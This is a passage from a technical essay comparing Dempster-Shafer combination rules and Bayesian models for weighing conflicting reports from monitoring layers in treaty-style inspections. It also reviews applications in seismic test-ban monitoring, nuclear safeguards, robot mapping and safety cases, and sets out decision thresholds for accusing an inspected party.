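Smets also recommended responding to a large conflict by finding its origin and revising the assumptions behind it, according to Denœux (2007) in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*. *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, an annotated list of Smets's work, describes a method for handling a sensor's message that a deceiver may have altered on its way to a coordination centre. Another paper on the list uses conflict to work out which sensors are observing the same target. Monitoring layers may also observe different things, since a current sensor may cover a whole building while attestation covers only some of its chips, and Martin warns against combining reports about different things.

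### Why K is a poor measure of disagreement

Two identical reports can have a high K when both layers are undecided. If two layers each put 0.5 on violation and 0.5 on compliance, K is 0.5, because Dempster's rule multiplies each layer's support for violation by the other's support for compliance and adds the two products to get K.

K also grows with the number of reports. Ten identical reports that put 0.6 on violation, 0.3 on compliance and 0.1 on the whole frame have a K of 0.97, higher than the 0.92 in the running case. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* points out that K approaches 1 after many combinations, so it no longer distinguishes a real problem from a side effect of the arithmetic. The paper proposes keeping only the part of the conflict that reflects opposition between the reports.

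Measuring the distance between two mass functions avoids the problem with identical reports, since the distance between them is zero. But under the distance measure that Martin prefers, the sensor's alarm is 0.69 from a vacuous report, so a disconnected layer would seem to contradict the sensor.

Martin corrects for this by multiplying the distance by one minus a degree of inclusion, which measures how far the sets in one report fit inside the sets in the other. The corrected conflict between the alarm and a vacuous report is zero, as it should be. But Martin defines inclusion in both a strict and a lenient way, and the two give different results in the running case. The conflict between the alarm and attestation's silence is 0.47 under the strict definition and zero under the lenient one, because both reports leave some mass on the whole frame, which contains every set. Martin acknowledges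 that researchers have not agreed on a measure, so an inspectorate should not let any single conflict score decide whether it investigates.

### The main rules applied to Zadeh's example

Most alternative rules start with the same products as Dempster's rule but treat the conflicting part differently. In Zadeh's example of the two doctors, that part is 0.9999 of the total.

| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Remaining mass |
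|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the whole frame |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on {meningitis, concussion}, 0.0099 on each other pair |
| PCR5 | 0.49985 | 0.49985 | 0.0003 | none |
| Murphy | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | none |

**Smets's rule** leaves the conflict on the empty set, which stands for "none of the listed hypotheses". It suits cases where all the sources are reliable but the list may be incomplete. Pichon and Denœux (2010) justify it formally in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, and contrast this with the "ad hoc" nature of many rival rules. The mass on the empty set would prompt an inspectorate to look for an explanation it had not considered. But this warning disappears if the inspectorate then calculates pignistic probabilities, because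 that step rescales the masses and makes a tumour certain again.

**Yager's rule** assigns the conflicting belief mass to the whole frame, which represents total ignorance. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule*, by Smarandache and Dezert, explains that the rule treats the result as unreliable wherever the sources conflict. This is reasonable if a contradiction means that neither source can be trusted. When the layers conflict strongly, the result would not overstate the evidence, but it would leave an inspectorate knowing almost nothing, including where to look.

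**Dubois and Prade's rule** assumes that when two sources contradict each other, one of them is right. It gives the conflicting mass to the union of their claims, so here the result is that the patient probably has meningitis or concussion. This would help an inspectorate with several hypotheses narrow its search. If the only hypotheses are violation and compliance, their union is the whole frame, and the result is the same as Yager's.

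**PCR5**, a later rule in the redistribution family that Smarandache and Dezert introduced, returns each conflicting product to the two claims that produced it, in proportion to their masses. It splits the 0.9801 from meningitis and concussion equally, and each 0.0099 from one of those diagnoses and a tumour 99 to 1. This makes sense if one of the two sources is right and each source's chance of being right is proportional to its mass. That assumption is unjustified for an untested layer, because the layer's mass depends partly on a guessed detection rate.

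PCR5 also reduces the mass on a tumour to 0.0003, although each doctor gave it 0.01 and it was the only diagnosis they shared. Daniel objects to the same reduction in a similar rule by Yamada, which gives almost identical numbers. Dempster's rule gave a tumour 0.015 after discounting both doctors by 1%.

**Murphy's rule** averages the mass functions and then combines the average with itself by Dempster's rule, once for two sources and twice for three. Averaging is appropriate if one source is right and each is equally likely to be right. Combining the average with itself treats it as if several independent sources had reported it, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. An inspectorate would get a compromise that weights every layer equally.

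The rules disagree just as much about the running case:

| Rule | Belief in violation | Belief in compliance | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 on the whole frame |
| Smets | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.92 on the empty set |
| Yager; Dubois and Prade | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.92 on the whole frame |
| PCR5 | 0.44 to 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.55 | under 0.01 on the whole frame |
| Murphy | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.03 on the whole frame |

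*A protocol for selecting a rule of combination* (El-Mahassni, 2019) gives a procedure for choosing a rule for sensors that detect cyber attacks. If the true attack may be missing from the list, the analyst uses Smets's rule. Otherwise, if at least one sensor's report is unreliable, the analyst uses the disjunctive rule, which assigns every product to the union of the two sets, whether or not they conflict. If all the reports are reliable, the analyst uses Yager's rule when they partly contradict each other and Dempster's rule when they don't. In the paper's example with three types of attack, Dempster's rule ranks the second type slightly ahead of the first, the disjunctive rule ranks the first slightly ahead, and Yager's rule ties them.

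The protocol is useful because it makes the analyst state the assumptions before seeing the answer. But it would not help much in the running case, because an inspectorate that doubted any of its layers would have to use the disjunctive rule. Under that rule, one alarm and one silence would give complete ignorance, however good the two layers were, because the union of violation and compliance is the whole frame.

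### Results that depend on the order of combination

Dempster's rule gives the same result in whatever order the reports arrive. Smets's rule and the disjunctive rule share this property, called associativity, but Denœux notes that the rules proposed for managing conflict generally lack it. In the running case, the order matters if the inspectorate combines one report at a time:

| Last report combined | Yager: belief in compliance | Yager: plausibility of violation | PCR5: belief in violation | PCR5: belief in compliance |
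|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor's alarm | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| The interviews' silence | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Attestation's silence | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Under PCR5, violation has more support than compliance if the alarm is combined last, but compliance has more support if either silent layer is combined last. An accused state would have good reason to contest a finding that depended on the order in which an analyst combined the evidence.

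In *On Kenn's Rule of Combination Applied to Breast Cancer Precision Therapy*, Dezert and Tchamova (2023) use a simple counterexample to show that a medical method's combination rule is also not associative. They argue that this casts doubt on the method's ability to support good treatment decisions. Their objection applies equally to the redistribution rules that Dezert helped to develop.

An inspectorate could avoid order dependence by combining all the reports at once, since most of these rules have a version for any number of sources. It would have to keep every original report and repeat the whole calculation when a new one arrived. This is easy with three layers, so order dependence is more a reason to use the rules carefully than a decisive objection to them. Smarandache and Dezert suggest storing the unscaled products and a running total of the masses as a shortcut for PCR1, their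 first redistribution rule.

PCR1 has a worse fault, which Smarandache and Dezert describe as severe. In their example, two sources give a hypothesis a combined mass of 0.570, and adding a vacuous third source lowers it to 0.507. An inspected party could exploit this by asking for extra layers that provide no evidence. Smarandache and Dezert designed later versions to fix the fault.

### Are the alternatives real alternatives?

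Haenni's *Are alternatives to Dempster's rule of combination real alternatives?* (2002) is a comment on a paper about managing conflict. Denœux describes a related defence of Dempster's rule, that poor results often come from an incorrect or incomplete model of the problem and that the rule usually works well when applied properly.

The defence is convincing for Zadeh's example, because Dubois and Prade's rule and Yager's rule each depend on an assumption about the sources that the analyst could have written into the model. Dubois and Prade's rule gives the same masses as Dempster's rule does when the analyst assumes only that at least one doctor has named the right disease. Yager's rule amounts to assuming that doctors who contradict each other have both told us nothing.

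*Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* objects that analysts often lack the information to do this, because some problems are not repeatable and nobody can assess an expert on a problem that has never occurred before. The same difficulty applies to an untested layer. But changing the rule does not supply the missing information. When PCR5 combines attestation's silence with the sensor's alarm, it splits the conflict 52 to 48 in favour of the sensor. That split is also a judgement about which layer to trust, and the inspectorate would struggle to defend it because nobody made it deliberately.

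An assumption written into the model is easier to challenge and test. If the inspectorate states that attestation has a one-in-five chance of being blind, the accused party can dispute that number and engineers can look for evidence. Consistent with this, Martin concludes that no single combination rule is best and that the choice should follow from the assumptions an analyst can make.

### Evidence that two layers share

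Denœux designed the cautious rule for sources that may share evidence. Suppose two teams analyse the same recording from the current sensor, and each puts 0.975 on violation and 0.025 on the whole frame. Dempster's rule multiplies the two frame masses, which leaves 0.0006 on the frame and raises belief in violation to 0.9994. The cautious rule keeps the smaller of the two frame masses, so the second analysis of the same recording leaves belief in violation at 0.975.

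For more complicated reports, Denœux breaks each mass function into simple pieces, each concerning one set, and keeps the stronger support for each set. The rule works only if each report assigns some mass to the whole frame. It is associative, and combining a report with itself leaves it unchanged.

The cautious rule can discard evidence when the sources are independent. If the inspectorate used it for the two silences in the running case, the interviews would have no effect, because attestation supports compliance more strongly. Adding the alarm by Dempster's rule would then give violation a belief of 0.80 instead of 0.69. The cautious rule also doesn't resolve contradictions. An alarm and a silence support different sets, so combining those two reports with the cautious rule gives the same masses and the same K as Dempster's rule.

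The inspectorate must therefore decide which layers share evidence, based on whether they could be wrong for the same reason. Daniel warns that agreement alone does not settle this. A weather forecast, a postcard and a photograph might all indicate that Brest was sunny on 1 April 1910 and still be separate pieces of evidence, while two X-rays taken in one session mostly repeat the same information. Two probes with unrelated faults are less likely to raise a false alarm together than one is alone, so Daniel goes too far in calling the results of any sensors that measure the same characteristic fully dependent.

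### A Bayesian model of broken layers

Martin, Osswald and colleagues (2008), in *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs*, say that modelling is probably the hardest step in combining evidence, but that only the combination step can take conflict into account. A Bayesian model can account for conflict without a special rule. The analyst adds a hidden variable for whether each layer works, and the layers' reports update the probability that each layer works together with the probability of violation.

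For the running case, suppose there is a 2% chance that the sensor has developed a fault that makes it alarm on half of all visits, whatever the chips are doing. Attestation and the interviews each have a 20% chance of being blind, meaning that they alarm no more often for a violator than for anyone else. Working layers have the error rates assumed earlier, and the faults are independent. The probability of each report is then an average over the working and broken states:

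| Report | Probability under violation | Probability under compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation, silence | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.278 | 0.99 |
| Sensor, alarm | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.794 | 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0296 |
| Interviews, silence | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 | 0.9 |

With a 1% prior, the products are 0.00128 for violation and 0.0261 for compliance, which gives a 4.7% probability of violation. The model also gives the probability of each explanation of the alarm. The last column of the next table assumes that inspectors get the same three reports on each of three visits, and that any fault or blindness lasts throughout.

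| Explanation | Before any report | After one visit | After three identical visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 1% | 4.7% | 12% |
| Compliance, with a faulty sensor | 2% | 32% | 88% |
| Compliance, with chance false alarms | 97% | 63% | 0.3% |

The disagreement changes how much the inspectorate trusts each layer. After one visit, the probability of a sensor fault rises from 2% to 32%. If there is a violation, the probability that attestation cannot detect it rises from 20% to 71% after one visit and exceeds 99% after three. The Bayesian model allows for both explanations, whereas methods that discount whichever layer disagrees with the majority would attribute the disagreement only to the sensor.

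The inspectorate can also check how improbable the reports were under its original model, which assumed that every layer worked. One visit with this pattern had a probability of 1.8%, and all the patterns at least as improbable add up to 3.9%. That is unusual, but not enough to reject the model. Three identical visits had a probability of about six in a million, but any particular long record is improbable, so this figure is useful mainly in comparison with another model's. Under the hidden-variable model, the same record has a probability of about two in a thousand, 320 times as high. This is strong evidence that something more lasting than chance is causing the disagreement.

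K does not provide this check. It would have been zero if all three layers had alarmed, but under the original model that pattern had a probability of 0.36%, a fifth that of the pattern that produced a K of 0.92.

### Why investigation should come before averaging

When detection rates are unknown, an alarm from one layer and silence from another should not carry equal weight. If a layer has a false-alarm rate of 0.02 and a detection rate of only 0.2, its alarm multiplies the odds of violation by ten. Its silence reduces those odds by less than a fifth, and nobody has shown that the silent layers have a higher detection rate.

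Averaging ignores this difference between alarms and silences. The plain average of the three layers' masses puts 0.325 on violation, and adding a disconnected fourth layer would lower that to 0.244. Averaging also produces a number that seems to resolve the disagreement, when a simple check might explain it.

The sensor is the obvious place to start, because inspectors control it and can test it for the fault without guessing how a violator might hide. After three identical visits, the model's probability of violation is 12%. Testing the sensor then lowers that probability to below 0.1% if the sensor is faulty, or raises it to 98% if the sensor is sound.

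The test also makes the result less sensitive to the guess about blind layers. If the chance that each silent layer is blind is anywhere from 5% to 50%, the probability of violation after three visits ranges from 2% to 37%. Finding the sensor sound would change that range to 88–99%, and finding it faulty would bring the probability below 0.3% for every value in the 5–50% range.

Even a 98% probability of violation would not yet justify an accusation, because the model omits the possibility that a compliant owner might be running harmless but unlisted work that sets off a working sensor on every visit. If the inspectorate had given that possibility a 1% chance among compliant parties, the probability of violation after the sensor passed its test would be about 3% instead of 98%. Inspectors would therefore need to ask what else was drawing the current, and verify the answer, before taking any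 further step against the party.

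## What applications and controlled comparisons have shown

Most of the examples so far are invented, so they show how a method behaves with particular numbers but not how often its conclusions are right. Researchers have also proposed belief functions for nuclear monitoring, used both frameworks to map buildings with robots, and reviewed attempts to calculate confidence in safety arguments. The nuclear proposals rest mostly on hypothetical or simulated cases. In robot mapping, where researchers could check the results against the truth, the strength they gave each sensor reading mattered more than the choice between Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule.

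### Identifying explosions under the test-ban treaty

Seismologists who monitor the ban on nuclear tests must distinguish explosions from earthquakes. *Probabilistic Integration of Seismic, Hydroacoustic and Infrasonic Data* (Der, McGarvey and Shumway, 2000) describes a program, built for a US defence agency, that uses Dempster's rule to combine nine kinds of evidence about an event, such as the shape of its first seismic waves and whether underwater sensors detected it. The frame contains five types of event: a single explosion on land, an underwater explosion, a multiple mining explosion, a mine burst and an earthquake. Some evidence separates only groups of these. For example, comparing an event's long-period and short-period waves can distinguish most explosions from earthquakes but reveals little about the type of explosion. The program can therefore put mass on "some kind of explosion",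 and later evidence can narrow this down.

Der and colleagues chose Dempster–Shafer theory because a full Bayesian analysis needs prior probabilities and the joint distribution of all the measurements, which are often unavailable. But their program avoids needing the joint distribution only by treating the nine kinds of evidence as independent, which a Bayesian could also do.

The program also assumes a prior implicitly. It sets its masses from curves fitted to past events in the region, giving a group more mass the higher its curve is at the new reading. If each kind of evidence sorts the five types into separate groups, Dempster's rule multiplies the same curve heights as Bayes' rule. Once the evidence has separated all five types, the masses equal the Bayesian probabilities for a prior of 20% on each type. Few seismologists would choose that prior for a region with thousands of earthquakes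 for every underwater explosion.

Der and colleagues tried the program on two invented events, using "totally made-up data" modelled on published results. In one, all the evidence suggested a single explosion, and support for that hypothesis rose steadily. In the other, the evidence conflicted, so support rose and then fell, and the program ended up weakly favouring a mine burst. They found that the output imitated human reasoning quite well, but that does not measure its accuracy.

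The frame does not include the violation, a nuclear explosion, as a separate hypothesis. The nine kinds of evidence cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one, and Der and colleagues say that proving an explosion was nuclear would take a release of radioactive material. An inspectorate could copy one feature of their program, which can repeat the calculation many times with slightly different masses to show how much the result depends on them. However, the size of those changes comes from the scatter in past data, and an untested layer has no past data on violators.

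### Expert ratings in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not using civilian nuclear programmes to make weapons. In the mid-1990s, as the agency looked for better ways to detect undeclared activities, safeguards researchers proposed Dempster–Shafer theory as the basis for a new information system. They described safeguards as gathering evidence that no undeclared activity is taking place, which is also an inspectorate's task when none of its monitoring layers has detected anything. They offered the theory as a way to combine evidence from diverse sources but did not test it on a violation.

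Later work concentrated on ratings by IAEA experts, who assess indicators that a state has the processes needed to make nuclear material. *A cumulative belief-degree approach for nuclear safeguards evaluation* (Kabak and Ruan, 2009) combines these ratings by adding up the belief that an indicator reaches at least a given level. If the experts put 0.5 on "high" and 0.3 on "medium", the belief in at least "medium" is 0.8. *Improving nuclear safeguards evaluation through enhanced belief rule-based inference methodology* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2009) uses a set of rules to assess a state's nuclear activities from information about the indicators.

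Kabak and Ruan demonstrate their method on a numerical example, and Liu and colleagues use a case study. These demonstrations show that analysts can do the calculation. Testing whether the verdicts are accurate would require applying the method to old records of a state whose true activities later became known, such as Iraq, whose secret weapons programme inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War.

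Much of this research concerns missing ratings. In *A cumulative belief degree-based approach for missing values in nuclear safeguards evaluation*, Kabak and Ruan point out that there are more than 900 indicators and that experts' evaluations are usually incomplete. In *An evidential evaluation of nuclear safeguards*, Gao and Deng (2019) assign a missing value to a set of possible values instead of choosing one. Belief functions suit this problem because an unrated indicator can be given a vacuous belief function. A Bayesian would get the same result by leaving the indicator out.

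However, a missing rating may not be neutral. If violators withhold the relevant information half the time and compliant states a tenth of the time, a gap in the record is five times as probable under violation as under compliance. An analyst who treated the gap as vacuous would reward concealment. A missing rating also differs from a silence, which means that a layer operated and detected nothing. Methods for missing ratings therefore don't help an inspectorate decide how much weight to give a silence.

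There is even less evidence for using belief functions to guard nuclear material. *A Transferrable Belief Model Representation for Physical Security of Nuclear Materials* (2010), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that Smets's version of the theory can improve the automatic detection of security violations from sensors and human judgement. It supports this claim with several classic thought experiments, which can expose odd behaviour in a method but cannot measure its error rate.

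### Monitoring technologies without a track record

*Hints and Evidence* (Newton, 2024), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, makes the argument for belief functions that best fits untested layers. Newton argues that new technologies make it hard to evaluate a treaty with methods that need historical performance data, yet its designers still need quantitative advice. Newton also criticises the common practice of scoring each component separately and adding up the scores, because this ignores how the components affect one another.

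Newton's solution is the theory of hints, a form of Dempster–Shafer theory in which the analyst states the assumptions that connect a report to a conclusion and assigns them probabilities. Suppose inspectors find a container's seal intact. If nobody could have opened the seal without leaving a trace, nothing has left the container. An analyst who gives that assumption a probability of 0.8 has a belief of 0.8 that nothing has left.

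The advantage is that everyone can see which assumption the conclusion depends on. But the theory doesn't provide the 0.8, and a new technology lacks this kind of performance figure.

Newton applied the method to variations on a simple hypothetical inspection to see which were preferable. Comparing designs can require less information than judging whether a party cheated. Suppose a designer is considering adding a second, independent seal, and each seal has the same unknown probability r of being secure. The belief that nothing has left would be r with one seal and 1 − (1 − r)² with two. Two seals are better for every r between 0 and 1, so the designer can rank the options without knowing r. An inspectorate deciding whether a particular party cheated cannot so easily do without an estimate of r.

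Bayesian work on treaty monitoring has reached a similar stage. *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* (Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues, 2024) presents a Bayesian method for inspections that count nuclear weapons and other treaty-limited items. The calculation starts from an assumed level of trust and uses simulated inspection data. Simulation lets researchers vary the conditions and compare monitoring systems, but it includes only the kinds of cheating that its designers put into it.

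In 2025, Los Alamos researchers followed Newton's paper with a practitioner's guide, *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals*. It is a general tutorial with weather forecasts as examples, so it provides no evidence about treaties. Its "open-world" analysis could still be useful when layers contradict each other. This technique lets a source rule out some hypotheses while leaving open everything else, including possibilities that nobody has listed.

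In the guide's example, Alice is certain that it will not hail and puts 0.9 on there being no snow either. Bob is certain that it will not rain and also puts 0.9 on there being no snow. Dempster's rule then puts 0.99 on something other than rain, snow or hail, such as sleet. The remaining 0.01 rules out only rain and hail, so snow is still possible.

An analyst could treat the running case in the same way. The two silences would count against prohibited training, the alarm would count against the declared work, and the conflict mass of 0.92 would become belief in some unlisted activity. Smets's rule puts the same mass on the empty set, which is a less helpful label. But the mass would also be 0.92 if the owner had forged the attestation records, and the owner could then cite it as evidence for an innocent explanation.

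### A controlled comparison in robot mapping

Robot mapping allows a better test, because researchers can compare a map with the real or simulated building. In Berlenko and Krinkin's experiment, robots mapped spaces divided into small square cells, each either occupied or free. A laser beam that bounces off a cell (a hit) is evidence that the cell is occupied, and a beam that travels through it (a pass) is evidence that it is free. One version of the software combined these readings by Bayes' rule and another by Dempster's rule.

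Berlenko and Krinkin first set the strength of the readings separately for the Bayesian and belief-function versions. A pass lowered the probability that a cell was occupied from 50% to 38% in the Bayesian version but to 17.5% in the belief-function version. With three simulated robots, belief functions produced boundaries that were 12% sharper, meaning the estimated probability changed more abruptly at the edges of objects. They then matched the inputs so that any single reading produced the same probability in both versions. The belief-function boundaries became 22% less sharp than the Bayesian ones, although neither combination rule had changed.

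With this matching, which used pignistic probabilities, Bayes' rule did better on every measure in all 15 runs of each simulation, but usually not by much. With one robot, it classified 99.25% of cells correctly, compared with 99.12% for Dempster's rule. With three robots, the figures were 98.5% and 97.4%. On laser data from two real buildings, Bayes' rule was 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate. The maps were about equally useful for planning routes, and both versions found a path for 99.8% of 500 simulated journeys.

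Berlenko and Krinkin repeated the single-robot simulation after matching the readings by normalised plausibility. This time belief functions had slightly sharper boundaries and better Brier scores (the average squared error of the probabilities), and the two methods tied on accuracy. In their closing discussion, they describe the Brier result as favouring Bayes' rule, but their figures show the opposite.

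Berlenko and Krinkin attribute the Bayesian lead under pignistic matching mainly to the rescaling in Dempster's rule, which they say slows its response to contradictory readings. The arithmetic for a single cell points to a different cause. This table gives the probability that the cell is occupied, using pignistic probabilities for Dempster's rule:

| Readings | Bayes' rule | Dempster's rule, pignistic matching | Dempster's rule, plausibility matching |
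|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hit | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.932 |
| 2 hits | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.991 |
| 1 hit, 1 pass | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.857 |
| 5 hits, 5 passes | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

With pignistic matching, Dempster's rule gives a lower probability than the Bayesian method after two hits, even though there is no conflict to rescale. When one hit contradicts one pass, the two methods give exactly the same answer. The gap arises because masses set from pignistic probabilities understate each reading's likelihood ratio. A hit has a ratio of 7.4 in the Bayesian version, but Dempster's rule uses a factor of only 4.2.

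Plausibility matching restores the full ratio. The remaining differences come from a cap on the Bayesian probabilities and from the final conversion to pignistic probabilities. This conversion always moves the result slightly further from one half, which improves the Brier score when most cells are already on the correct side, as they were in this simulation.

When sensors have known error rates, comparing the single probabilities that the two methods produce therefore mostly shows how the researchers set the inputs and converted the outputs. Changing the inputs alone shifted the comparison of boundary sharpness by 34 percentage points. An inspectorate that has to guess its detection rates could easily introduce a larger error through those guesses than by choosing the wrong framework.

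The experiment also leaves out much of what an inspectorate would face. A robot may read the same cell many times, while an inspectorate may get only a few reports. Berlenko and Krinkin scored single probabilities rather than the interval between belief and plausibility, which they consider the main distinguishing feature of belief functions. In the real buildings, they could score only the 13% to 14% of cells with enough separate readings to establish the truth. This excluded the unexplored edges of the map, where ignorance is greatest and an interval might be most useful.

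Berlenko and Krinkin found mismatched inputs in earlier mapping research too. Some researchers had set the strength of the readings separately for each framework. In one paper, Krinkin and co-authors changed the method of aligning laser scans when they introduced belief functions, so nobody can tell which change improved the maps. Berlenko and Krinkin suggest that mismatched inputs explain at least part of the advantage reported for belief functions. That is plausible, but they demonstrated the effect only in their own experiment.

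The same check is worthwhile in other fields. The Johns Hopkins aircraft-identification system described earlier improved when its developers derived its masses from likelihoods, as plausibility matching requires. In *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, Brodzik and Enders (2007) constructed an example in which Dempster's rule puts the probability of an outcome between 2/7 and 3/7, while their probability calculation puts it between 0 and 1/4, so the ranges don't overlap. Their calculation treats the two sources as partial descriptions of one fixed distribution, whereas Dempster's rule treats them as independent evidence. The example therefore compares two assumptions about the sources, much as Lemmer's urn did, and gives no reason to expect one framework to perform better when both use the same assumption.

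### Confidence in safety arguments

Engineers in many industries, including rail and offshore oil, face a related problem when they write a safety case, which combines evidence such as test reports with an argument that a system will operate safely. Researchers have proposed various ways to calculate how much confidence such an argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian networks, which connect uncertain claims through conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a close relative, and one used a weighted average.

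Only two of the 12 techniques came with an empirical assessment. More often, proposers presented one example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then varied it to see whether the same technique could give an implausible answer. They got implausible answers from nine of the ten techniques whose examples they could reproduce, including five from the Dempster–Shafer group and three that used Bayesian networks. A single counterexample doesn't show how common such failures are, so these counts can't show which framework fails more often, but they do show that neither framework protects against a bad model.

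One of the Bayesian-network techniques calculates confidence in a claim as a weighted average of confidence in its parts. If a claim has ten equally weighted parts, an analyst who has full confidence in nine and none in the tenth gets a confidence of 0.9 in the claim, even if the tenth part is essential.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply with a method that uses only ordinary probability and, they argue, escapes Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. The method accounts for why a claim has several supports. If the claim needs all of them to be true, confidence falls as their number grows, so 20 independent supports with a confidence of 0.95 each give only 0.36. If they are different checks on the same claim, confidence can rise with each one. Their earlier method treated every support as necessary. They no longer recommend it for general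 use because it always gave very low confidence and hardly responded to the argument's structure.

An inspectorate would need both kinds of calculation. Each of its three layers separately checks whether the party is complying, but each check depends on several conditions that must all hold. For example, the absence of an alarm from the current sensor is informative only if the probe is calibrated, its reference recording is genuine and all the power passes through it.

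Bloomfield and Rushby also use Fréchet bounds, which limit a combined probability when nobody knows how its components are related. With the detection rates assumed in the running case, a violator has a 1% chance of escaping all three layers if they work independently. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, the miss rate of the best layer. This is a simple way to guard against overlooked dependence, but it still relies on the assumed detection rates.

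Avoiding the known counterexamples answers one of Graydon and Holloway's objections but does not meet their demand for controlled experiments or historical studies. Bloomfield and Rushby present the numbers as a supplement, to be calculated only after reviewers have checked the argument's logic and looked for ways it could be wrong. They acknowledge that figures can mislead, as they did before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, when managers relied on quantitative risk estimates despite their engineers' concerns. But they point out that words can mislead too, as when officials disagreed before the Bay of Pigs invasion about what a "fair chance" of success meant.

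### A violator who can choose

None of these studies tests either framework when detection rates are unknown and the violator adapts to the monitoring, although treaty researchers have recognised the problem for years. Chen, Dale and colleagues (2016), from four US national laboratories, warn in *Developing a System Evaluation Methodology for a Warhead Monitoring System* that a cheating party would know the verification system's limits and plan to minimise its chance of detection. They say ordinary statistical methods may be enough for honest mistakes, but measuring performance against a cheater requires game theory, which analyses how each side would respond to the other's choices.

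The same paper contains figures that illustrate why. Inspectors measure a container to confirm that it holds a real nuclear warhead, and the measurement wrongly rejects a real one 1% of the time. The figures are hypothetical. For three other objects that a party might present instead, they give these detection rates:

| Object presented | 60-minute measurement | 120-minute measurement |
|---|---|---|
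| A | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.23 | 0.96 |

Testers who tried each object equally often would report an average detection rate of 0.67 for the longer measurement. If the prior probability of cheating was 10%, a measurement that raised no alarm would lower it to 3.5%. But a violator who knew these figures would present object B, and the correct probability would be 8.1%. Dempster's rule would not prevent this error, because its masses would come from the same average.

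A more informative trial would let one team study the monitoring system, choose its own methods of evasion, and cheat on some days but comply on others. Analysts would not know which days were which, or how well the layers would detect the team's methods. They would use each framework to report a probability of cheating and a range before the organisers revealed the truth. Kimpson's experiment had known answers but no adaptive opponent. Even in the proposed trial, a skilled team might prepare less thoroughly than a state would.

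## Turning the combined result into a finding that can be defended

Once the inspectorate has combined its layers' reports, it can close the matter, ask the owner for clarification, inspect the site or accuse the owner of a violation. In the running case, the same three reports give a 2.2% probability of violation under the assumed detection rates, a range of 0 to 34% assuming only that d ≥ f, and a belief of 0.69 with no prior. These results can lead to different actions.

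### Deciding from a single probability

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, gives the standard calculation for deciding whether to accuse. Let F be the harm done by accusing a compliant party instead of leaving it alone, and M the harm done by leaving a violator alone instead of accusing it. Accusing is the better choice if the probability of violation, p, satisfies

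p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false accusation does three times as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold is 75%.

The inspectorate also has two milder options. Suppose a missed violation costs 100 units and a false accusation costs 300. An inspection costs 5 and finds 80% of violations, while a request for clarification costs 1 and exposes 30%. These figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

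| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Close the matter | 100p | below 3.3% |
| Ask for clarification | 1 + 70p | 3.3% to 8% |
| Inspect | 5 + 20p | 8% to 92% |
| Accuse | 300(1 − p) | above 92% |

The option of inspecting raises the threshold for accusation from 75% to 92%, because an inspection costs little compared with a false accusation.

With the assumed detection rates, p is 2.2% and the inspectorate should close the matter. With separate flat priors on those rates, p is 6.6% and the inspectorate should ask for clarification. If attestation catches only half of violators, p is 10% and it should inspect. Choosing a single value for an unmeasured detection rate may therefore determine which action the inspectorate takes.

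Researchers in other fields have also proposed thresholds that rise with the harm a mistake would do. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) suggests that military commanders judging whether a recording is authentic should require a probability of 0.70 before a reversible response without force and 0.95 before an attack in a populated area. An inspectorate could adopt a similar scale, but it should set the thresholds before it sees any reports.

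A threshold also affects whether parties cheat. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models a party that would prefer to violate but that monitoring can deter. It complies if compliance has the higher expected payoff. False challenges weaken deterrence, because a party that expects a challenge anyway gains less by complying. The inspector does best by making as few false challenges as possible while still deterring violations, though Weissenberger sees a case for a safety margin, since a small error could lead the party to cheat. The point at which the party would start cheating depends on the detection rates, so an inspectorate with untested layers cannot locate it.

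Good monitoring can still produce ambiguous results. In one of O'Neill's examples, a better indicator raises the detection rate from 0.30 to 0.76 and halves the false-alarm rate to 0.10, and the probability of cheating falls from 53% to 12%. Because cheating is less likely to begin with, an alarm leaves the observer only 50% sure of a violation, compared with 63% under the worse indicator. The observer is still better off, so an inspectorate should not judge its layers by how often they produce clear verdicts.

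### Deciding from an interval

If p could be anywhere from 0 to 34%, each action has a range of expected costs. The last column below gives its largest regret, meaning the most by which it could exceed the cost of the best action:

| Action | Cost at p = 0 | Cost at p = 34% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the matter | 0 | 34 | 22 |
| Ask for clarification | 1 | 25 | 13 |
| Inspect | 5 | 12 | 5 |
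| Accuse | 300 | 198 | 300 |
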